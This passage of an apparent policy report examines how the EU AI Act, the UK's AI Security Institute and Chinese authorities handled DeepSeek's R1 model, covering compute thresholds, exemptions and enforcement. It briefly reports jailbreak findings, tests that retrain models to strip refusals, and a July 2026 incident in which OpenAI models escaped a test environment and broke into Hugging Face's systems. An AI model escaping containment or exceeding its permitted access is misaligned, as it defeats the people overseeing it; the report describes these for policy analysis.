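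OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a form of "distillation", in which one model learns from another's answers. CSIS reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said there was "substantial evidence" for this. Even if the allegation is true, DeepSeek would not have to count the computing that trained OpenAI's models, only the far smaller amount used to generate the answers, if those were not public. A developer can therefore acquire some of the abilities of a very expensive model and stay well below the threshold.

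### V3 and R1 as one model

In early 2025, it was unclear whether R1 was a new model or only a "fine-tuned" V3, meaning V3 with some further training. Laura Caroli, who wrote the analysis for CSIS, thought that much depended on this. People involved in writing the Act told CSIS that they had not meant fine-tuning to trigger the full duties straight away. In Caroli's example, a law firm that fine-tunes GPT-4 on case law would only have to add a description of its changes to OpenAI's documentation.

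Under the European Commission's July guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For V3, the model R1 was built on, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 operations, and R1's extra training used less than a tenth of that.

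But the one-third rule is for companies that modify somebody else's model, and DeepSeek made both V3 and R1. When a developer further trains its own model, the Commission treats everything after the main training run as part of the same model. R1 and its update, R1-0528, are therefore legally later stages of V3. DeepSeek can't avoid the rules by describing R1 as mere fine-tuning, because it already has a developer's duties for V3. It also has to add the computing used in later training to the model's total, so enough further training on the same base would take the model over the threshold.

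The one-third rule would have mattered if somebody other than DeepSeek had made R1. If a start-up in Lyon had downloaded V3 in December 2024 and trained it exactly as DeepSeek did, for about $300,000, it would have had none of a developer's duties under this rule of thumb, because the training would have used less than a tenth of the computing needed to reach the limit.

That is hard to reconcile with the effects of the training, which made V3 much better at mathematics and, by DeepSeek's own figures, much easier to jailbreak. The Commission chose one-third because it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but R1 shows that a modification of about 3% can too.

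The Commission calls the one-third mark "indicative" and says its approach may change, so it could still decide that a small but powerful modification counts. A start-up would have trouble predicting such a decision.

Under an odd fallback in the rule, the start-up's limit would drop to 3.3 × 10^22 operations if it could not find out or estimate how much computing had gone into V3. R1's extra training probably exceeded that. The start-up would therefore have avoided the duties only because DeepSeek had been open about how it trained V3.

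DeepSeek is itself a modifier of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on which it built smaller models. Training those models to imitate R1 almost certainly took far less than a third of the computing used to train the originals, so DeepSeek probably has no developer's duties for them.

### The open-source exemption

R1 is clearly a general-purpose model. The European Commission generally counts a model as one if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, and V3 took about 33 times that. Its developer would normally have to:

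- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because a model's published weights reveal little about the data used to train it.

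R1's MIT licence allows everything the AI Act's open-source exemption requires, but Caroli doubted that R1 qualified. The Act's preamble excludes models that a developer "monetises", which can include using personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek reserved the right to use personal data to meet its legal obligations or for tasks "in the public interest", and CSIS took this to go further than the preamble allows.

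The guidelines weaken this objection. The Commission treats personal data as a form of payment when people have to provide it to get or use the model. DeepSeek's app requires users to provide data, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. The Commission also accepts that a developer can sell optional services alongside a free model. R1 therefore probably qualified, at least in its downloadable form. It could still be argued that R1 did not qualify, because the app is also a way of putting R1 on the market and most Europeans who tried R1 presumably used the app.

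If the exemption applies, DeepSeek doesn't need a representative for R1 under the AI Act, so the AI Office might have to write to the company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek has a representative in Vienna whom privacy regulators can contact under the GDPR, but that is a separate role.

The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. It is meant to spare developers some transparency paperwork when they have already made their model public. But people can't tell from public weights whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and publishing the weights makes it easier for an attacker to use the model if it could. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

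Some of these duties suit an open-weight model badly. Protecting R1 from theft achieves little when anyone can download it. DeepSeek also can't see what happens on other people's machines, so it would often not learn of an incident. The duty to test and reduce risks would have been the most useful, but only before DeepSeek published the weights.

### Designation below the threshold

A model can be in the stricter class without reaching 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate a model if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used and the number of users. The stricter duties normally begin when the Commission notifies the developer of its decision. After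 six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give new reasons.

In early 2025 there was a reasonable case for designating R1 as a systemic-risk model. R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming, it had more parameters than most models, and its app topped the download charts. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called it "highly likely" that the Commission would at least consider designation.

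The Commission could not use this power until 2 August 2025, however, and by then the case for designating R1 was weaker, because the model had fallen further behind the frontier. The Commission holds that the standard for "the most advanced models" rises as models improve. METR had found R1 roughly level with the best models of September 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

R1's reach might have been a better argument for classifying it as a systemic-risk model, since the Commission can also consider a model's impact. But while DeepSeek could count the app's users, nobody knows how many people use downloaded copies of the weights, which carry most of the frontier AI risk.

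A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the compute threshold, even if training has not finished. Below the threshold, developers have no such duty, and the Commission may designate a model but does not have to. The AI Act therefore gives the AI Office the power to act on a cheap, strong model like R1 but does not clearly require the office to examine it.

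### Europe's hope for cheap models

Many people in Europe wanted R1 to succeed. European AI companies had less money and fewer chips than their American rivals, and R1 was a sign they might manage with less. Mistral, the leading French developer, praised R1 as "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology", according to CSIS. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called DeepSeek "China's Mistral". On 29 January 2025, the day MLex reported on the AI Office's worries, the Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, an innovation plan that gave AI a key role in strengthening European industry.

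Caroli set out two ways in which the AI Office might treat R1, and each suited different companies.

If R1 counted as only a fine-tuned model, European companies that used similar methods would be exempt from almost all of the AI Act. Hundreds of start-ups might then compete with OpenAI and Meta, which would have to follow the strictest rules. But R1 would be exempt too, and only the GDPR would protect Europeans from it.

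If R1 was a general-purpose model in its own right, DeepSeek would have at least the basic duties, and the strictest ones if the Commission designated R1 a systemic-risk model. European companies that made similar models would have the same duties. Caroli thought this would suit American companies and Mistral, which were helping to write the code of practice that spells out the duties. It might also produce many systemic-risk models, when the Act's drafters had expected a handful. Caroli still recommended treating R1 this way because transparency and copyright rules would add little burden for European companies.

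The guidelines combine parts of each scenario. DeepSeek has the duties of a general-purpose model developer, roughly as Caroli recommended, though the Commission reached that result by treating R1 and V3 as one model. European start-ups that adapt R1 or V3 are free of those duties, as in the fine-tuning scenario, unless they use a great deal of computing power. Caroli's first scenario had also overstated how easily DeepSeek could escape the duties, because the law firm in its example had not made GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek made V3 itself.

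The conflict between safety and industry was smaller than it looked, at least for companies that only wanted to use R1. Aleph Alpha could offer R1 to German businesses whatever duties EU rules placed on DeepSeek. Stricter rules might have led DeepSeek to stop releasing models in Europe, but European companies would have kept the copies they already had.

The conflict was real for companies that hoped to build their own R1. A rule that covered R1 because of its abilities would also cover a European model with the same abilities, and the cost of testing would fall on a company with much less money than OpenAI. It is hard to justify exempting such a model on safety grounds, since a criminal could misuse it just as easily. Lenient treatment of R1 itself probably did little harm, given how weak it was at cyberattacks in METR's and the US government's tests. The greater harm is likely to come later,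 if a far more capable model is built with the same cheap methods.

### Second thoughts about the threshold

In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the compute threshold for systemic risk should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with direct measures of what models can do.

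Regnier also mentioned the opposite problem, that many models were probably already above the threshold. Raising the threshold would spare many developers, and Out-Law noted that this would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, made under pressure from European industry and the Trump administration. The natural response to R1, however, would be to lower it.

Lowering the threshold would not have worked well, though. The Commission would have had to cut it by about two-thirds to include V3, and the lower threshold would also have covered Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI points out that that model took around twice as much computing as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, and as these improve, any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

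The problem with a compute threshold extends to developers other than DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with little computing power try to keep up by using it more efficiently. In one year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Capability tests would assess such companies' models better than a compute threshold, but they are harder to run and easier to dispute, and a developer can't know the result before it starts training.

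In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission left the threshold at 10^25. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" when explaining the lower threshold for general-purpose models, and said it could add benchmarks and other indicators through further legislation. It relied on designation to deal with models like R1, which is a reasonable stopgap if the AI Office is regularly testing models below the 10^25 threshold.

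### The AI Office in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had enforcement powers, which Cornelißen (2026) lists by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model or have others test it (Article 92), and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can fine a developer, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). It will usually negotiate before ordering measures, and it can make a developer's promises binding, much as Italy's consumer authority did with DeepSeek.

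The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their stricter duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

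It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek received one of the requests. Virkkunen would not name the recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but adds that the Commission has not published the full list, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission has not confirmed a formal request to OpenAI or Anthropic. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, which could well describe DeepSeek. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents DeepSeek under the GDPR, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek received a request.

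It is also unclear whether the Commission has designated R1 or any later DeepSeek model. The V4 series now matters more than R1. If V4 started from a new main training run, the Commission would treat it as a new model, and DeepSeek would have had to comply from the day it released V4 rather than from 2027. A successor would not need to be enormous to reach the threshold. A model with twice V3's active parameters, trained on 50% more tokens, would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The safety assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned in 2026 has the AI Act's term "systemic risk" in its title, but a company can commission such a study for a model of any class.

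Developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties. Those that don't have to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. DeepSeek took no part in drafting the code, and it is unclear whether the company has signed it since.

Under the code, developers also have to decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The risk owner it describes is a manager inside the company. This could work well in a company that cooperates, but it gives the public less protection from one that doesn't, which is when it matters most to have a public body responsible for the risk.

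The AI Office has few staff for this work. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. These few dozen people must track every leading developer worldwide, as well as any cheaper model that might deserve designation.

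American companies have taken up much of EU officials' attention. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said afterwards that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Enforcement was difficult partly because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. That exemption would not have protected DeepSeek in R1's case, since the company had released the model.

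In September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Recalling R1 would achieve little, since nobody can retrieve the copies already downloaded. A fine might not help either, because the Commission would have as much trouble enforcing it in China as Berlin's privacy regulator expected to have.

The AI Office has opened a complaints channel, which any person or organisation can use to report a suspected breach within the Office's remit, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Belgian and Portuguese consumer groups that complained about DeepSeek's handling of data in January 2025 could use it to raise the danger of R1 helping someone build a weapon. However, they would have to name a duty that DeepSeek had broken, and for R1 those duties do not take effect until August 2027.

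## The United Kingdom: personal choice for users and testing by a government institute

When R1 came out, Britain had no AI law, but it did have the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a team of government scientists set up in 2023 to test advanced models. In early 2025, ministers told the public that using DeepSeek was a personal choice, and they did not ban it by name from officials' devices. When a member of the House of Lords asked about national security, the government pointed to AISI's testing, but it is unclear whether AISI tested R1.

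### The first weeks

On 28 January, eight days after the release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told The News Agents, a British podcast, that what was coming out of DeepSeek was "fantastic" and that Britain should be doing the same. But he had not downloaded the app and did not plan to. He thought people needed to make their own choices because the government had not "had time to fully understand it", and he also called this "a good reason to warn against it". He named the censorship built into the model as a flaw. He would not say whether the government was investigating DeepSeek, only that it routinely looked into such advances.

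The Guardian's *Experts urge caution over use of Chinese AI DeepSeek* (2025) reported the same day that officials were monitoring any national security threat to data and would not hesitate to act if one emerged. It was unclear what action they had in mind.

Three days later, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, told Bloomberg that downloading the app was "a personal choice", but that users should know how DeepSeek would use their data. In private, according to Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won't Ban It Yet*, officials asked businesses to be careful about what they shared with DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps, because the Chinese state might get hold of it. Keir Starmer's government was trying to improve relations with China at the time, which may help explain why the public warning was milder.

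Clark also mentioned a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which Britain was about to submit to a European standards body. The government had planned the code long before R1 appeared.

By 10 February, Kyle was talking about competition. Shortly before attending the AI summit in Paris, he told the Guardian that "western, liberal, democratic" countries must lead the AI race. Milmo (2025), in *West must take lead in AI race, warns UK technology secretary*, interpreted this as a veiled warning to China. Kyle's concern here was mainly who would build the best models, rather than whether R1 was safe.

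LBC's *DeepSeek usage a 'personal choice' for public, Government says* (2025) reported that on 17 February, after DeepSeek had suspended downloads in South Korea, Kyle's department repeated that using DeepSeek was a personal choice for members of the public. The department added that new AI tools must have security "built in from the outset", but announced no requirement that would force DeepSeek to comply.

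Personal choice is a reasonable policy when the person choosing bears most of the risk. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Guardian that it was fine to ask the chatbot about Liverpool football club, but he would not give it anything sensitive or private. Someone who ignores that advice mostly risks their own privacy, unless they upload other people's data.

The policy of personal choice cannot address frontier AI risk, because the victims of an attack planned with R1's help would have had no say in whether the attacker used it. Ministers never claimed that it could. Their advice was about the app, and they said almost nothing in those weeks about the downloadable weights.

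### The Information Commissioner's questions

Britain kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, so its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had powers much like those of Italy's Garante, but it used them more slowly. LexisNexis' *DeepSeek AI* (2025) recorded on 29 January that the ICO had issued a caution about transparency and users' rights.

On 31 January, the day after the Garante's order, someone made a freedom of information request to the ICO. It asked for any questions the ICO had sent DeepSeek about the company's legal basis for training AI on personal data, or about its data protection impact assessments, which are studies of the privacy risks of a planned use of data. The ICO (2025) replied on 19 February that it had no such documents because, at the time of the request, it had not contacted DeepSeek on either subject. The reply does not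 rule out contact about something else.

On 24 February, the ICO told the news service MLex that it had written to DeepSeek to ask how the company protected UK residents' data. *DeepSeek under scrutiny by UK privacy watchdog over data concerns* (Hersey, 2025) described this as an investigation. The trade publication Decision Marketing wrote in *ICO seeks answers from DeepSeek as privacy fears grow* that the regulator had "finally" joined the others.

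It is unclear how DeepSeek answered or whether the ICO did anything more. The ICO was clearly responsible for dealing with the misuse of personal data in Britain, with a duty to look into complaints and the power to issue orders. But its questions became public almost four weeks after the Garante's, and it does not seem to have followed them with anything as forceful as the Italian order.

### Official devices: approval instead of a ban

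On 3 February, MPs asked the Home Office and the Cabinet Office whether they had considered banning DeepSeek for officials. The Home Office replied a week later, in *Home Office* (Kearns and Johnson, 2025), that the government already had a "robust set of security policies" and kept them under review. The Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare (2025) gave a similar answer the next day in *Government Departments*. She added that when officials process government information, they should use only "corporately assured" AI tools, presumably meaning tools that their organisation had checked.

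Another MP asked for the government's view of Australia's decision to ban DeepSeek from all its government devices. Oppong-Asare replied on 3 March that security and technology teams must approve any app before officials download it to a government device.

Under this rule, DeepSeek's app is not allowed on government phones until somebody approves it. For most officials, the result is probably the same as under the Czech ban. The rule also covers later Chinese chatbots without a new decision for each one. Much like the Czech exemption, it allows a department to run R1 on its own servers if its security staff are satisfied.

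A ban by name is firmer because individual departments cannot make exceptions. The British government had banned TikTok from official devices by name. Staff and suppliers also learn from such a ban what the government thinks of a product. NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, published its reasons at length. Britain's nearest equivalent, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), does not appear to have published a warning about DeepSeek. Ministers mentioned the NCSC mainly as a source of expertise for AISI.

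The approach also depends on each administration interpreting the guidance in the same way. The Scottish Government told Futurescot that its AI policy followed the UK framework, yet it placed "no restrictions" on staff using DeepSeek and let them download it to government devices (*No restrictions on staff use of DeepSeek says Scottish Government*). The framework's ten principles include legal, secure and responsible use, but the Scottish Government apparently did not think they ruled out a chatbot that sends every message to China. Scottish civil servants could therefore install the app without the approval that their colleagues in London needed.

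Christakis and Raj list nine allied democracies that banned DeepSeek from government devices, including Australia, Japan and Canada, but not Britain. The omission is accurate, but it makes British practice look less strict than it was, at least in London. There is no sign that Britain later followed the broader American order of 2026.

### What AISI could do without DeepSeek's consent

On 12 February 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the risk that DeepSeek posed to national security. Two weeks later, the science minister, Lord Vallance, replied in a single sentence that AISI examines advanced models for security risks, "wherever they come from" and whether or not their developers release them openly (Vallance, 2025, *National Security*).

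The answer describes AISI's general work. It does not say that AISI had tested DeepSeek's models, and it gives no assessment of them. A reader could infer that testing was under way in secret or that it had not yet been done.

AISI's main job is to test new models before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). It advises ministers and developers on what it finds. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, delay a release, block an app or withdraw a product. American companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

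AISI's lack of power to compel access hardly mattered for R1, because it could download the weights on 20 January and start work without asking. It could also run tests that a company might not allow on a closed model, such as retraining R1 to remove its refusals or to make it better at agent work. These tests are closer to what a determined attacker would do than typing questions into a chatbot.

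However, AISI could only start testing R1 after its release. A tester who finds a serious problem in a closed model before release can ask the company to fix it. By the time AISI could examine R1, thousands of people could already have had copies, and AISI could at most tell ministers what the model was capable of.

AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of R1, and it is unclear whether it has published one of any later DeepSeek model. Kyle gave a reason in his Munich speech of 14 February 2025, when he said of AISI's tests of models from all countries that the government "can't discuss these results publicly" but would share them with allies.

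Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or of a jailbreak that still worked, could help people cause harm. But METR and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, both published scores for R1 without revealing much that attackers could use. AISI could have published a short conclusion, such as whether R1 gave a novice more help with biological weapons than earlier models did. Biology is the area with the least published evidence, and AISI was unusually well placed to provide more.

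Kyle did announce one general finding in Munich, that attackers could get around the safeguards of every model AISI had tested. He did not name the models, but if R1 was among them, the finding agrees with what Cisco and DeepSeek itself reported.

### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle used the same speech to rename AISI the AI Security Institute. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* names DeepSeek once, near the start, as proof of how suddenly innovation can arrive. Kyle did not call R1 dangerous. He later said that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to "scrutinise all models regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". He had therefore instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. He was presumably thinking of DeepSeek, whose release 25 days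 earlier had shown that a company with no ties to AISI could produce a strong model.

He also assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access", which was accurate because AISI had no power to bar anyone from the market.

Ministers presented the new name as a clearer label for the same work. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), quotes Kyle as saying that AISI's work "won't change". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to both Houses ten days later, also said the team had always had these priorities.

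AISI gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to study whether models could help with dangerous science. Kyle ruled out AISI work on bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with those matters elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce bias and through its work on AI assurance.

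Censorship was the only flaw in DeepSeek's model that Kyle named on 28 January, but seventeen days later he told the institute that would test such models not to work on freedom of speech. The programmes he pointed to dealt with discrimination and with how British organisations adopt AI, and neither was an obvious place to examine how a Chinese chatbot answers questions about Tiananmen Square. No part of the British government seems to have been responsible for slanted answers, or at least Kyle did not identify one.

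AISI's work remained centred on frontier AI risk. Kyle listed as risks chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over advanced AI, which he said would be "catastrophic". The documents support the ministers' account on this point.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government wanted to use frontier AI in defence. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate the risks of doing so, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

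The government gave her some grounds for this on the day of the speech, when it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement came from a separate unit, but both it and AISI belonged to the same department, which was trying to attract AI companies while testing their models. AISI also relied on those companies' goodwill for access. None of this applied to R1, because AISI needed nothing from DeepSeek. It was probably freer to be blunt about R1 than about almost any American model of similar ability, so its public silence is more disappointing.

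### An adviser to ministers who had no law to use

AISI came closer than any other British or European body to having a duty to assess the frontier AI risk from R1. After 14 February 2025, it had a minister's public instruction to test models like R1. The instruction was not set in statute, so a later minister could drop it without asking Parliament. AISI had no power to act on its findings, so by the test of ownership it was an adviser.

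Kyle himself is a better candidate for owner. He was in charge of AISI and answered to Parliament. If AISI had told him in March 2025 that R1 gave real help with making a pathogen, he could have warned the public, briefed allies and asked British companies to stop hosting the model, but he had no AI law under which to order them to stop.

Parliament would also have found it hard to hold him or AISI to account for missing a danger, because it could not see the test results. MPs also struggled to arrange a meeting with the institute. In September 2026, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that they had asked for one in July and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date when members would be away at their party conferences. AISI and senior officials did give evidence to the committee the following month, at the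 start of a long-term inquiry into AI safety.

### The AI bill that has not come

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring in "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. By October 2026 it had introduced no such bill, Rough found. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power either.

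The promised law probably would not have covered DeepSeek. In the summer of 2024, few people in London would have counted a Hangzhou start-up backed by a hedge fund among the "handful" of leading developers. A law that named companies or used a compute threshold like the EU's could easily have missed R1.

Pressure for a bill grew during 2026. In a House of Lords debate in June, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

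Responsibility within the government then became harder to follow. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished Kyle's old department within days (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described technology policy as scattered across government. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the department had still not been placed elsewhere, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

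The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet and works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its letter about OpenAI's escaped agents, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to him at both departments.

Ten days after that letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI bill and a single regulator to enforce it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's approach to AI was yet fit for purpose. A single regulator would make it clearer who to blame, but it would have to cover everything from biased hiring software to biological weapons, and the more common complaints could easily take up most of its time.

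In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave the most detailed account of what was missing. The committee praised AISI's research but noted that it "is not a regulator". It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, hears about incidents, or gets its way when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee was also particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

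Five of the ten gaps that the committee listed in the British framework directly concern models like R1, but filling them would have helped less than one might hope.

| Gap | What filling it could have changed for R1 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm | AISI would have had a standard for judging its results |
| No legal power to get access to models | Earlier tests, if DeepSeek had cooperated before the release |
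| No mandatory incident reporting | Reports from companies hosting R1, but not on private copies |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Orders against the app or British hosts, but no recall of the weights |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Conditions on publishing the weights, if DeepSeek had obeyed them |

Filling two of the five gaps would have required DeepSeek's cooperation before it published anything. The company told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, and it would probably have given the UK government a similar answer. The first gap is the easiest to fill and needs no foreign company's consent. If the government had said in advance how much help with a weapon was too much, AISI's tests would have led to a decision more easily.

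### Burnham's Cabinet committee

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told senior MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He read aloud part of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. AISI remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The government also published the letter, so in this case, at least, the public could see AISI's advice.

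Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, which he wants to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- People can control AI and step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

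The last principle is hard to reconcile with open weights. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", but a developer that publishes its weights cannot choose who gets them. Taken literally, the principle would rule out releasing a dangerous model the way DeepSeek released R1, though Burnham did not say so. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the laboratory leaders he had spoken to or planned to speak to came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, none of which is a Chinese company.

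The Cabinet committee deals with one of the weaknesses of 2025, because ministers from several departments can now decide together and the prime minister would find it hard to claim that the risk was somebody else's responsibility. But the committee cannot give itself legal powers over companies. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests, so access was still voluntary.

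The government did promise to pass a different law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tightens security rules for essential services, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would make AI-assisted attacks less damaging, whoever built the model, but the bill doesn't require developers to find out what their models can do.

A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. In a BBC interview reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he said that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and warned that Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone.

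That is a serious objection for closed models. OpenAI could keep a new model out of Britain rather than submit it to a compulsory test, and British companies would then fall behind their competitors. The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because DeepSeek has no practical way to keep a free download out of one country. AISI also doesn't need a law to obtain such a model once it is public. Parliament could require AISI to test important open-weight models promptly and publish its conclusions, without demanding anything from a foreign company.

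Parliament could also require companies that host these models in Britain to add a filter like the one that made R1 safer in DeepSeek's own tests. Some hosts might move abroad to avoid the rule, and it would not cover private copies, but a British court could enforce it against the companies that remained.

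## China: promotion of DeepSeek by leaders, local governments and the military

On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a gathering of entrepreneurs. By early March, 72 Chinese provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek's models, and military units had begun asking contractors for products that used them. The central government had told officials and state companies to use more AI, but there is no evidence that it ordered them to choose DeepSeek. There is also little evidence that anyone promoting the model was responsible for assessing whether it was dangerous.

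### Liang's two invitations

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January. That afternoon Liang attended a symposium at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was collecting comments on the draft of the government's annual work report. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, Liang was the only participant from a company that makes large language models. The other speakers included two senior bankers, a deputy director of the National Library and a world champion gymnast.

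Li's staff presumably drew up the guest list before R1 came out, so someone senior had already noticed DeepSeek, perhaps because of V3. But the premier also wanted views from education, culture, health and sport, and the state broadcaster's account of his remarks covers the economy and innovation in general and does not mention AI. The Czech agency NÚKIB later cited Liang's attendance as a sign of close ties to the state, but it is better evidence of official interest than of state money or control.

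The February meeting with Xi was a stronger signal. *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, a South China Morning Post report published in The Star, describes the meeting as designed to show Beijing's support for private business, particularly technology companies. Afterwards, a city official who wanted to adopt DeepSeek could be fairly sure that nobody would object to the choice of company. The meeting doesn't show that the state had helped to develop R1.

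Other evidence of earlier support is mostly general. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, a US House report from April 2025 placed DeepSeek in a state-sponsored development scheme, the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor. Ruby Scanlon, of the Center for a New American Security, argues that R1 came out of China's success in combining government support with private incentives. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders came to see AI as a field where state-directed development could help close the gap with the United States, and published a national AI plan in 2017.

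DeepSeek could have benefited from all this, for instance through the supply of trained engineers, without receiving a grant for R1. Liang also had money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had at one point managed more than 100 billion yuan.

In a later investigation, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the broader claim that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help China's leading AI developers to bear heavy losses. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders in January 2025, so the claim about shareholders can't apply to it at that time, but subsidised computing is harder to rule out.

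### From one district to 72 governments

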